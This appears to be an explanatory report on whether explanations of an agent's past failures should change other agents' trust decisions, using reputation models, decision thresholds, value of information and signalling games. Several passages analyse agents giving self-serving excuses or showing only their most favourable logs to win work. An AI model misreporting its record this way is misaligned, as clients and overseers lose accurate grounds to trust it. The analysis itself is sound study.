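# Does explaining an agent's past behaviour help other agents trust it?

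## What the question asks

Software agents are programs that act for someone with some independence. They buy data, book transport, write code, and increasingly hire other agents to do part of a job. An agent that depends on another must judge whether that other agent will perform, usually from its past results. Sometimes those results include failures, and the agent that failed, or somebody who has studied its records, can sometimes say why. An explanation of past behaviour is a statement of why an agent acted as it did. The question is whether hearing one changes what other agents then do, and whether it helps them choose better.

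Suppose a delivery agent has done eight jobs, of which six succeeded and two failed, and a client agent has a new shipment to send. The delivery agent tells the client that a subcontractor caused both failures and that it has since replaced that subcontractor. The client can hire the delivery agent and leave it alone, hire it and pay to check its work, or go elsewhere. In this report, the delivery agent is the explaining agent, because its past needs explaining, and the client is the trusting agent, because it must decide whether to rely on the other. A choice of this kind, with something at stake, is a trust decision.

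The case follows one in *Incorporating Mitigating Circumstances into Reputation Assessment* (Miles and Griffiths, 2015), in which a provider's poor service came from a sub-provider it no longer uses. Miles and Griffiths call this a mitigating circumstance because the bad result came from the temporary context of the job, not from the provider's own ability. If the same subcontractor still worked for the delivery agent, the explanation could be true and still give the client no reason to expect better service. They also acknowledge in a footnote that relying on a bad sub-provider may itself show poor judgement, in which case the old failures remain partly relevant after the sub-provider has gone.

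### Trust as a belief and trust as a decision

A person can trust something in one sense but not in another. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) separates "reliability trust", an estimate of how likely something is to perform, from "decision trust", the willingness to depend on it in a given situation. In the paper's example, an old, worn rope hangs from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire if there were no other way out, even though their estimate of its strength is the same both times.

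The client, too, may come to think better of the delivery agent and still go elsewhere, because a rival has a cleaner record or because the shipment is too valuable to risk. An explanation has been shown to matter if the client chooses differently than it would have on the same record without the explanation. A higher trust rating on a questionnaire does not show this. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust among language-model agents by their choices. In its survival game, checking a teammate's work costs a coin and relying on a wrong answer can be fatal, so an agent that skips a check is risking its survival on the teammate's answer.

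A third outcome is easy to confuse with these two. An explanation might leave the client's best guess unchanged, at three successes in four, say, and only make the client surer of it. That reduces uncertainty but can be of no use to the client. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven language models 324 scenarios in which to rely on, check or assist an imperfect partner. They specified all costs and probabilities so that they could calculate the best choice exactly. In 74 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two collaborators before deciding about a replacement. In 17 of those, neither test could have lowered later costs, even if it had been free. Gemini 3.8 Flash still bought a test in 12 of the 17, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 15. What the models learned about their collaborators had no bearing on what they should do next, and a true and interesting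 explanation can be just as irrelevant to a client's decision.

More trust is not always the aim. Calibrated trust means relying on a partner as much as the evidence and the stakes warrant, which is sometimes very little. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes judging success by appropriate delegation, checking and intervention rather than by users' approval. By that standard, an explanation that wins the delivery agent the contract does harm if the agent's new subcontractor is as bad as the old one.

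### From explanation to result

For the explanation to do the client any good, five things have to happen in order:

1. The client understands it. A program that reads only star ratings can do nothing with a sentence about subcontractors.
2. The client believes it. The delivery agent wants the job, and would gain from this story whether or not it were true.
3. The client's estimate of the delivery agent shifts. A client could accept every word and still expect an agent that picked one bad subcontractor to pick another.
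4. The client's choice changes. If it would have hired at a 75% chance of success, moving to 90% alters nothing, unless the client now drops a check it would have paid for.
5. The result improves: more shipments arrive as agreed, or the client spends less on checking and backup for the same result.

Success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next, and the last two steps differ more than one might expect. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, the cheapest policy is to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeds and switch to a performance-based one after it fails. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance-based contract after a success and a fully guaranteed one after a failure. Both models responded to the evidence in the right direction, but they bought too much protection each time. An experimenter who recorded only whether the choice changed would have scored this as good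 judgement.

### What counts as an explanation

After a failure, an agent might also offer a record, an apology or a promise, all of which resemble an explanation. A record states what happened, for example that a firm carried jobs three and seven and both arrived late. A provenance record is a structured log of who did what, with what inputs and in what order, that other agents can query. An apology expresses regret or accepts blame, and need not mention a cause. A promise concerns the future. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) bases its whole account of trust on promises. It treats trust as the likelihood that an agent will keep its promise, and mistrust as the rate at which others check up on it. On that account, an agent can earn trust without saying why it failed.

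Justification is the concept closest to explanation. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) defines it as an argument for accepting a decision, which need not be connected to how the system reached that decision. For example, a delivery agent that picked its route at random could still defend it well by saying "The coastal road is usually the quickest." The paper uses "faithfulness" for the degree to which an account matches the system's actual logic, so a faithful explanation names what caused the behaviour. These definitions are for machine-learning systems and human users, but a client agent needs the distinction at least as much, because a good defence of a past choice does little to help it predict the next one.

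Rosenfeld and Richardson also describe the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that an explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" This fits the delivery case, where the client wants to know why two jobs failed when six did not. If the blamed subcontractor also carried the six successful shipments, its involvement alone cannot explain the difference, and the client should ask what else was different about the two that failed.

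Real messages mix these types. The delivery agent's two sentences contain an explanation (the subcontractor caused the failures), a claim about the present that could be checked against a record (the subcontractor has gone), and a hint of a promise that things will go better. If the client hires the agent, any of the three may have persuaded it. An experiment has to separate their effects to show that the explanation increased trust.

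Explanations also differ in the sort of cause they name, and each sort bears differently on the future:

- An outside cause, such as a flood or a subcontractor, lets the client discount a failure to the extent that the cause has gone away.
- An intention concerns what the agent was trying to do. "I held your parcel back to deliver medicine first" shows that the agent was able to deliver on time and chose not to, and the client must ask whether it would choose the same way again.
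- An account of reasoning shows how the agent got from what it knew to what it did. If it trusted an outdated map, the failure will recur on every route where the map is wrong.
- An admission of inability ("I cannot keep goods frozen") should cost the agent all frozen shipments and might well win it more of the others.

That last kind shows why a single scale from distrust to trust is too crude. The admission lowers the client's trust in the agent on one task and can raise it on the others, and both changes may be correct.

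The agent giving the explanation and the one receiving it may each be a conventional software agent, a language-model agent or a person, and a third party working from records may explain on the agent's behalf. Many conventional agents follow the belief-desire-intention design, in which the program stores its beliefs, goals and plans explicitly and can draw its explanation from them. A language model generates its explanation as new text, which may not match what produced the behaviour. A person or a language model can take in an explanation in almost any wording, while a conventional program needs a format its designers foresaw. Beaumont, Yan and Collier (2025) work on this problem of format in *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State*. In their example, a self-driving car brakes for a pedestrian whom the car behind has not detected. The car behind asks why, and the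 answer must be in terms that differently built software can use.

### Where the question comes from

The question arises partly from dissatisfaction with reputation scores. Online markets let customers rate providers, then combine the ratings to summarise past results and predict future ones. Nunes, Taylor and colleagues (2019) observe in *Explaining reputation assessments* that effective methods for doing this exist and that they typically reduce reputation to a number. According to *Justified Assessments of Service Provider Reputation*, a summary by the British research funder UKRI of a project that Miles led, a customer cannot ask why the score is what it is, and so cannot tell whether it fits the job at hand. New firms suffer most, because one bad review weighs heavily in a short history. The common remedy is to give recent ratings more weight, which Miles and Griffiths consider crude.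 A freak event last week then counts for more than years of representative work, and old results lose weight even where they came from circumstances just like today's.

A more fundamental objection came from the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, treat trust as a set of beliefs about another agent. The core ones are that it is able to do the task and that it is willing to, meaning that it intends to act and will persist. Alongside these internal factors stand external ones: opportunities, resources and interference. They define the degree of trust as a product,

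degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness,

where each term is the strength of the corresponding belief, between 0 and 1, and they assume that the terms are independent. Even a high product does not settle the decision, because the trusting agent also has a threshold for risk, and may find some possible losses intolerable however unlikely they are.

Suppose one client blames circumstances for the delivery agent's failures, so it sets opportunity at 0.75 and the other two terms at 1. A second client blames incompetence, so it sets ability at 0.75 and the rest at 1. Both arrive at a score of 0.75. If they then learn that the old subcontractor has gone, the first client should raise its score close to 1, while the second has little reason to change its score. The original score alone would have hidden this difference. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that bad conditions call for safeguards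 and guarantees, while a weak partner calls for training or motivation. They also count skill at recognising and creating opportunities as part of an agent's own ability. Choosing subcontractors is surely such a skill, so the subcontractor is hard to classify as purely a matter of circumstances or of ability.

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue against the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that in commerce the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. They grant that he would be right if trust were only a probability, but reply that the probability has to be based on something. A father who wonders whether a young man is safe company for his daughter asks his son what the young man is like, rather than asking for a percentage. This reply is weaker against Williamson than they allow, since a good enough estimate of the risk may be all the client needs when choosing. Reasons are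 more useful when conditions change and the client must work out how far the old estimate still holds. The argument is conceptual and leaves open whether actual agents use reasons in this way.

Research on teamwork supplied a more practical motive. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues argued that explanations should help mixed teams of people and software because people could predict an agent better and so fit their actions to it, and would trust it more and so act on what it told them. They tested this with 16 people, who each played two rounds of a block-collecting game with a software partner. The partner reported what it saw and did in both rounds, and in one it also gave its goal ("to search for an orange block"). Players rated how good an idea they had of what the partner was doing at 6.1 out of 7 with the explanations and 5.1 without, but the teams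 were no faster, taking 596 seconds with them and 593 without. One reason Harbers and colleagues suggest is that the task was simple enough for players to infer the partner's goals from its actions, which would have made the explanations redundant. The partner was also explaining what it was about to do, and had no failures to account for.

Most later work on explanation has focused on human listeners. Omicini (2020) argued in *Not just for humans* that explanation should also be a basic tool of communication between agents, and Yan (2025) calls it crucial for trust between them in *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents*. These are reasons to build agents that explain themselves to each other, but they assume that explanation helps agents trust each other, which still needs testing.

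### Three games

Experiments on trust often use simple games from economics instead of tasks like deliveries. Anyone can cooperate or hand back money in these games, so a bad result doesn't reflect a lack of skill. It reflects a partner's choice, or an accident if the rules allow one.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. With commonly used payoffs, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, but both players score less if both defect than if both cooperate. When the same pair plays many rounds, each can react to the other's history, so a past defection may be worth explaining. Some versions add action noise, a set chance that the game flips a player's intended move, so a player who defected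 may be telling the truth when it says it meant to cooperate.

In the version of the trust game used in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), a sender starts with $10 and passes any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender passes on all $10 and the receiver returns half of the resulting $30, both finish with $15; if the receiver returns nothing, the sender finishes with nothing. Choosing how much to send is a trust decision. An experimenter can separately ask how much the sender expects to get back, and a sender who expects more back does not always send more. In *Social Priors* (2026), a version of the language model OLMo given "antisocial" training expected slightly more back from a full $10 than a version given "prosocial" training ($13.2 against $12.6), but it sent an unfamiliar person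 only $1.1, while the prosocial version sent $3.4.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each player receives a sum and secretly decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players. With four players, 10 coins each and a multiplier of 1.6, everyone ends with 16 coins if all contribute everything. If one player keeps all 10 while the others contribute everything, that player ends with 22 and the others with 12 each. Each coin contributed returns 1.6 coins to the group but only 0.4 to its contributor, so contributing makes sense mainly for a player who expects the others to do the same. If the players see only the total, they cannot tell who held back, and anyone explaining a shortfall may first have to establish who was responsible.

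## When an explanation should change a decision

Suppose the delivery agent's explanation is true and the client knows this. Whether a client could have good grounds for believing it is a separate problem. The client still has to work out how much the explanation should change its estimate of the delivery agent, and whether that change is large enough to make a different choice better.

### From a record to an estimate

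A client that has seen eight jobs cannot know the delivery agent's true success rate. Six successes in eight suggest 75%, but an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would produce exactly that record about one time in five, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would do so about one time in seven. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, represent this uncertainty with a beta distribution, a curve over all the possible success rates from 0 to 1. The curve is high at the rates that fit the record well and low at those that fit it badly. Before the first job it is flat. After s successes and f failures its average is

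expected reliability = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2),

which is the client's best estimate of the chance that the next job will succeed. In Jøsang and Ismail's own example, seven successes and one failure give 8/10, or 0.80. The delivery agent's six successes and two failures give 7/10, or 0.70. This is lower than 75% because the flat starting curve works like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which pull a short record towards one half.

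The width of the curve reflects how unsure the client is. *Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for reliability engineers, gives the variance of a beta distribution, which for a record of this kind comes to

variance = (s + 1)(f + 1) / [(s + f + 2)² × (s + f + 3)].

For the delivery agent that is 21/1100, or 0.0191, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14.

*Trust beyond reputation* (2011) equates the flat starting curve with complete uncertainty, but a client could start with a different curve. According to *Bayesian Statistics*, reliability studies don't choose starting curves consistently. One used a curve equivalent to 3 successes and 1 failure, and another used one equivalent to 7.2 successes and 0.8 failures. With those curves, the delivery agent's record gives 0.75 and 0.825 instead of 0.70. A client's assumptions about strangers can therefore matter nearly as much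 as a good explanation.

### The threshold for relying

Whether 0.70 is good enough depends on the stakes. Let G be what the client gains if the shipment arrives and L what it loses if the shipment fails, each relative to going elsewhere, and let p be the estimated chance of success. On average, hiring pays pG − (1 − p)L. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, takes from the sociologist James Coleman the rule that one agent trusts another when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Rearranged, the rule is to rely on the other agent when p is above

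threshold = L / (G + L).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, the threshold is 0.75, the point at which hiring and going elsewhere are equally good. Medical theorists use the same rule to work out when a doctor should treat a patient who may not have the disease, though doctors have not widely adopted it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is also 0.75 when the benefit is one third of the harm.

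With a beta estimate, p is above the threshold exactly when (s + 1)/(f + 1) is greater than L/G. The delivery agent's record gives 7/3, or about 2.3, but the client needs more than 3.

A human client may want better odds than this. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*, asked people how likely a good outcome had to be before they would give up a sure payment. People required a higher chance when the outcome depended on another person's choice than when they faced an equivalent gamble. The threshold above is therefore right for a client that cares only about the average payoff, but somewhat too low to predict what people do.

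### Setting failures aside

Based on the full record, the client would lose 0.20 on average by hiring the delivery agent (0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20), so it goes elsewhere. It then learns that a subcontractor caused both failures and has since left. If the client sets both failures aside, six successes and no failures remain, and the estimated chance of success rises to 7/8, or 0.875. The client would now gain 0.50 on average by hiring the agent (0.875 × 1 − 0.125 × 3 = 0.50), so it should.

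It need not forgive the failures completely. Jøsang and Ismail allow fractional feedback, so that a customer can record a partly satisfactory job, and the client can use the same device to count a failure as less than a whole one. If each of the two failures has weight w, the estimate is 7/(8 + 2w):

| Weight of each failure | Estimate | Average payoff from hiring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
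| 1 | 0.700 | −0.20 | go elsewhere |
| 2/3 | 0.750 | 0 | no difference |
| 1/2 | 0.778 | 0.11 | hire |
| 1/3 | 0.808 | 0.23 | hire |
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.50 | hire |

Discounting each failure by one third brings the client exactly to the threshold, and any larger discount makes hiring the better choice.

A client that forgives both failures entirely ignores Miles and Griffiths's objection about poor judgement. Partial discounts let the client give the objection some weight without treating it as decisive. The client has to estimate how much the old failures still reveal about the next job, but for this decision it only needs to know whether the answer is more or less than two thirds.

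Suppose the client reasons that the delivery agent made one mistake, its choice of subcontractor, which happened to spoil two shipments. Counting one failure instead of two gives 7/9, or 0.778, and the client hires. A client might instead excuse the first failure, which the delivery agent could not have foreseen, and count only the second, because the agent used the same firm again. That also leaves one failure, so the decision is the same. A client should still refuse only if it gives the failures more than two thirds of their original weight.

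The client has to set the weight in the formula using what it knows about how the delivery agent picks subcontractors. If the agent has used a dozen subcontractors and only this one was bad, a low weight is reasonable. If it has dismissed four bad ones in a year, the failures should count almost in full, even if each explanation is true.

Discounting by cause can give a very different estimate from discounting by age. Jøsang and Ismail's system includes a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1. Each time a new result comes in, the client multiplies the weight of every old result by this factor. Suppose the failures were the third and seventh of the eight jobs and the factor is 0.9. The estimate then falls from 0.70 to 0.68, because the failure on job seven keeps 90% of its weight while the early successes fade. With the explanation, it would have risen to 0.875. Taylor, Barakat and colleagues,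 in *Reputation assessment*, describe systems that weigh old results by how closely their circumstances match the present job. One of them, POYRAZ, uses only the ratings from relevant past dealings. To do this, a client needs to know which circumstances mattered, which it can learn from an explanation. In simulated marketplaces, researchers have tried discounts based on reported circumstances.

### Successes need explaining too

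A client that discounts failures by their cause must discount successes the same way. Once the subcontractor has gone, the shipments it delivered on time predict future deliveries no better than the ones it lost. Suppose it carried both failed shipments and four of the six successful ones. Excluding those leaves two successes and no failures. The estimate is then 0.75, and the client has nothing to gain by hiring. If the subcontractor carried five of the successful shipments, one success remains and the estimate is 0.67. This is lower than the 0.70 the client started with, even though the explanation was true and accounted for every failure.

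Explaining a success can also rightly lower trust. Suppose a client estimates an agent's reliability at 0.80, based on seven successes and one failure, and would hire it. The agent then explains that an unusually good subcontractor, who has since left, was responsible for four of the successes. That leaves three successes and one failure, so the estimate drops to 0.67 and the client should go elsewhere. Because the explanation helps the client but loses the agent a job, an agent that wants work has reason to explain its failures but not its successes.

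### When the client is surer but chooses the same

The average payoff from a single job depends on the agent's estimated reliability, not on how uncertain that estimate is. An agent with 69 successes and 29 failures has an expected reliability of 70/100, the same as the delivery agent's, but the variance is 0.0021 instead of 0.0191. The client still chooses a different agent, even though it knows this one far better than the delivery agent.

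An explanation can also give a client better reason to hire while making it less sure of its estimate. With two successes and two failures, the estimate is 0.50 and the variance is 0.0357. If a true explanation leads the client to set both failures aside, the estimate rises to 0.75, but the variance also rises slightly, to 0.0375, because the client has half as much relevant evidence. If the client stands to gain 1 or lose 1.5, its threshold for hiring is 0.60, so it should switch to hiring.

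*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) keeps these two quantities apart in a current use of the same mathematics, estimating the chance that a language model's partial solution will lead to a successful one. It describes a beta belief by its mean and by its concentration, which is how tightly the belief gathers around the mean. For a provider's record, the concentration is s + f + 2, and

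variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (concentration + 1).

Setting aside the two failures cuts the concentration from 6 to 4, which widens the curve. It also moves the mean away from one half, which narrows the curve, though by slightly less.

Whether an explanation reduces uncertainty can depend on how uncertainty is measured. When the client sets aside the delivery agent's two failures, the variance falls from 0.0191 to 0.0122, but Jøsang and Ismail's measure of uncertainty, 2/(s + f + 2), rises from 0.20 to 0.25. Taylor and colleagues explain that this measure falls as evidence accumulates, so it rises when the client sets some evidence aside. The client decides to hire the agent under either measure.

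Uncertainty still matters when it affects a further choice. In TRAVOS, one of the reputation systems that Nunes and colleagues work with, an agent asks others for their experiences when its confidence in its own estimate falls below a set level. An explanation that raised its confidence could make asking unnecessary. A client with many shipments to send might also try a little-known agent, because one job would teach it more about that agent than about one that has already done a hundred.

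In one set of simulated markets, a drop in buyers' uncertainty was a poor guide to how much their purchases eventually improved. *Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments* (Quattrociocchi and Conte, 2011) brings together several studies in which buyers asked each other about sellers of varying quality. In one version, buyers could pass on only their own opinions, while in the other they could also repeat what they had heard. "I don't know" answers stayed common in the first version and became rarer in the second. The average quality of purchases reached the same level in both, but it got there faster with hearsay, which is useful to a buyer. The buyers exchanged evaluations of the sellers without explaining the sellers' behaviour.

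An explanation can also change the client's estimate without changing its decision. An agent with forty successes and two failures has an expected reliability of 0.93. Setting the failures aside raises it to 0.98, and the client hires either way. By the shortcut above, the explanation would matter only to a client whose possible loss is between about 14 and 41 times its possible gain, such as one sending something irreplaceable. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which is a matter of degree, and a decision either to act or not to act. A change in the estimate, large or small, alters the decision only if it crosses the threshold.

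### What an explanation is worth

Before asking for an explanation, the client does not know what it will hear. The value of information is how much better it expects its decision to turn out if it hears the answer first:

value of information = Σ P(m) × [best average payoff given m] − [best average payoff now].

Here m is a message the client might receive and P(m) is its probability. The client finds the best choice for each message, averages the payoffs weighted by P(m), and subtracts what it could get by choosing before receiving a message.

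Suppose the client has seen the delivery agent's record and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a subcontractor, now gone, caused both failures. The estimate should be 0.875 if the subcontractor caused them and 0.70 if the delivery agent did. Before asking, the client's estimate is the weighted average, 0.2 × 0.875 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.735. This is above the 0.70 that comes from counting alone, because the client already allows for a good excuse. It is still below the 0.75 needed to hire, so a client that doesn't ask goes elsewhere and gets 0. A client that asks will learn one time in five that the subcontractor was responsible, and will then hire for an average payoff of 0.50. The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10, so the client should pay up to a tenth of what it gains from a successful delivery to ask.

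If the client thought the good excuse had a 40% chance, its estimate would be 0.77 and it would hire without asking, for an expected gain of 0.08. Asking would still be worth 0.12, now because a bad answer would stop it from hiring. Asking is worth the most, about 0.14, when the chance is two in seven, which puts the estimate before asking exactly at the 0.75 threshold. Explanations are worth most to a client whose estimate is close to the threshold and whose decision depends on the answer.

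If the gain and the loss are both ten times larger, the threshold stays at 0.75 but all of these values also grow tenfold, so an inquiry too expensive for a parcel may be worthwhile for a container. Any one explanation changes the estimate less when the record is long. For the agent with 69 successes and 29 failures, explaining away two failures raises the estimate only from 0.70 to 0.71. The client would have to set aside seven failures before it should hire the agent.

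On average, free information never makes a decision worse, and it is worth nothing if every possible answer would lead to the same choice. The statistician I. J. Good published this general result in 1967, and Skyrms sets it out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The useless tests that Chu and Huang's models bought were worth nothing in this sense. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, finds the same result in a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson, and shows that it changes under theories of choice that replace expected payoff with a rule more sensitive to risk.

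According to Skyrms, the proof assumes the client is sure that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best option. It also assumes that asking doesn't change the situation. Skyrms's example of a failure is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. An inquiry into the delivery agent's records could fail in a similar way if it took so long that the shipment missed its date.

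So far the client has had only two options. James criticises Coleman's model for this limit, because an agent that does not trust another can often monitor it instead. Suppose the client can pay 0.60 for a check that always catches a failing shipment in time to avoid the loss. Hiring with a check then pays p − 0.60 on average, which makes it the best option for estimates between 0.60 and 0.80. On the full record, at 0.70, the client hires the delivery agent and checks its work. After the explanation, at 0.875, the client still hires the agent but skips the check, saving 0.60. If the check cost only 0.30, the client should pay for it at both estimates, and the explanation would change nothing. Real checks are more complicated. In James's model, monitoring catches a shirking agent only some of the time, but it also makes the agent more likely to do the work.

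An explanation has value to a perfect reasoner only if it contains something the reasoner could not already work out. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves a version of this for machine-learning predictions. An ideal user gains nothing from an explanation computed entirely from data and a prediction that the user already has. The delivery client can gain from an explanation if it has seen only the counts of successes and failures, which do not show which subcontractor did each job. If it also had a complete provenance record, listing the subcontractor on every job and the ones still in use, the delivery agent's two sentences would add nothing for an ideal client. They could still help a real client that had not searched the record or had missed the pattern in it. Guo and colleagues therefore measure "behavioral value" separately, as the difference an explanation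 makes to the decisions of the people who receive it. The 0.10 in the delivery case is the value to an ideal client, and a real client that ignored the explanation would get none of it.

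## When an explanation deserves to be believed

The delivery agent can easily blame a bad subcontractor, and so could an agent that had no such excuse. The client therefore can't assume the explanation is true and has to decide how much weight to give it.

### Who else would offer the same excuse

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are only two kinds of delivery agent: reliable ones, which will deliver next time, and unreliable ones, which will not. After a failure, the client puts the chance that this agent is reliable at 0.6. It stands to gain 1 or lose 3 as before, so it needs 0.75 to hire. The agent then blames a subcontractor. From long experience, the client knows that 90% of reliable agents offer this excuse after a failure, and so do 30% of unreliable ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

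P(reliable | excuse) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 = 0.82.

Out of 100 such agents, 66 would offer the excuse and 54 of those would be reliable. That is enough for the client to hire. The result depends heavily on how many unreliable agents say the same thing:

| Unreliable agents offering the excuse | Belief after the excuse | Belief after silence | Value of information |
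|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 45% | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

At 45%, the excuse raises the client's opinion of the agent only to the threshold. At 60%, it still raises that opinion but cannot change the decision. At 90%, both kinds of agent offer the excuse equally often, so the client learns nothing from it.

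The calculation is easier to follow in odds. A belief of 0.6 is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the excuse multiplies these by 90/30, or 3, to give 4.5 to 1. The client needs 3 to 1, so an excuse will persuade it only if reliable agents offer it more than twice as often as unreliable ones. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves that one message is better news than another, for every listener who is not already certain of the agent's type, exactly when this ratio is higher for every pairing of a better type with a worse one. A message that all types send equally often is neutral. Two clients with very different opinions of the delivery agent should therefore agree on whether its excuse is good news, although it may persuade only one of them to hire.

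The formula does not depend on whether the excuse is true. If bad subcontractors let down reliable and unreliable agents equally often, and agents always complain when this happens and only then, every complaint is true but none helps the client tell the two kinds of agent apart. An excuse can even count against an agent. If reliable agents tended to accept blame, so that only 50% of them offered the excuse while 95% of unreliable agents did, hearing it would lower the client's belief that the agent is reliable from 0.60 to 0.44.

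The 30% of unreliable agents that offer the excuse get work and the rest do not, so the rest have good reason to start offering it. Once more than 45% offer it, clients should stop hiring on the strength of it. If talking is free and all agents want the job equally, the only stable outcome is one in which the excuse gets nobody any work. Game theorists call a message like this "cheap talk" because it is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked.

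### Cheap talk between partners with shared interests

Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker would suffer from being misunderstood. A delivery agent that has to pay for whatever thaws gains nothing by pretending that it can keep goods frozen. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the cases between complete agreement and complete conflict. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver's choice affects them both. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth is in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies errors in the proof and supplies a correct one, so the theorem stands.

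Suppose circumstances caused some share of the delivery agent's failures. Any share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and only the agent knows the true one. The client wants to discount the failures by exactly that share. The agent wants a discount ten points larger, but no more, because a client that overrates it will send it jobs it cannot do. For both, the harm from a wrong discount grows with the square of the error. The client can't rely on an exact figure from the agent. If the client believed the figure, the agent would add ten points. If the client then subtracted ten, the agent would add twenty, and so on.

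The agent can, however, credibly send two vague messages: "largely my fault" when the true share is below 30%, and "circumstances played a real part" when it is above. The client responds with the middle of each range, a discount of 15% or 65%. At a true share of exactly 30%, the agent would like a discount of 40%, which is 25 points from either response, so it is indifferent between the messages, but at any other share it prefers the honest one. The agent could credibly send three different messages if it wanted only five points more than it deserved, but the client could learn nothing from any message if the agent wanted 25 points more.

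This is a simple case of Sobel and Crawford's general finding that, under some further assumptions, messages become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike. An agent that gets its fee whether or not the parcel arrives doesn't share its clients' interests in this way, and wants every client to forgive every failure.

### Claims that the client can check

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, starts from the opposite assumption, that sellers can keep quiet but cannot lie, because anyone can verify their statements afterwards at no cost. In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the label gives no number, a buyer should conclude the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". By the same logic, "at least six" means exactly six.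 Since buyers assume the worst the label allows, the seller does best to give the true number.

Similar reasoning applies to a delivery agent that can open its logs. Suppose the logs would clear it of both failures, one or neither, with equal probability, and that clients pay more the more reliable they think an agent is. On the earlier figures, clients who saw the logs would estimate its chance of success at 0.875, 0.778 or 0.70, for an average of 0.784. An agent whose logs clear it of both failures will open them. Clients then know that a silent agent has at most one good excuse, so their estimate for silent agents drops to 0.739. Now an agent with one good excuse also gains by opening its logs. Only agents with no excuse stay silent, so clients rate silent agents at 0.70, compared with 0.784 if no agent could open its logs.

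Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" about whatever is missing, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

This chain of reasoning can easily fail. In Milgrom's main model, the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but a client usually can't. Suppose half of all delivery agents keep no logs, whatever their quality. A silent agent may then have no logs to show, so the client's estimate for silent agents settles at 0.763 instead of 0.70. This is above the 0.75 threshold, so the client hires them, including those whose logs would have shown that both failures were their own fault.

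An agent's incentive to disclose its logs also depends on the kind of decision the client makes. Milgrom's buyer orders a little more for every improvement in expected quality, so a salesman with a good product always gains by revealing more. Agents have less reason to disclose when the client pays a fixed price and only chooses whether to hire. If the client would hire an agent that discloses nothing, based on the average estimate of 0.784, no agent gains by opening its logs, and the client never finds out which agents it should have refused.

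Limited attention also weakens disclosure. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable items. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item shown, but he still learns less than he would from full disclosure. Similarly, a client who has time to read only five of an agent's fifty job logs should expect the agent to show the five best.

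### Guarantees in place of reasons

Some claims are too difficult to convey or verify. Grossman observes that a doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to ulcer research might first have to give the patient four years of medical training. A doctor can quickly claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody can easily check that.

Grossman applies this to excuses for past failures. A lawyer could explain why each past loss was not the lawyer's fault, but it would be much simpler to charge a fee such as $1,000 for a loss and $10,000 for a win. The client can easily see who won and never has to judge the explanations.

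The delivery agent could likewise promise to pay the client 4 if the shipment fails. This would turn the client's loss of 3 into a gain of 1, the same as if the shipment had arrived. The promise would cost a more reliable agent less, averaging 0.50 per job for an agent that succeeds 87.5% of the time and 1.20 for one that succeeds 70% of the time.

In Grossman's model, even a seller with no competitors offers a full guarantee, because buyers would take anything less as a sign of poor quality. Good and bad sellers offer the same contract, so buyers purchase without ever learning which kind they have dealt with. A guarantee can therefore change a client's decision without changing its opinion of the agent. The result holds only if buyers can see whether the product failed and cannot cause the failure themselves. The seller must also be able to pay, which is doubtful for a software agent that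 its owner can delete.

### Partners that meet again

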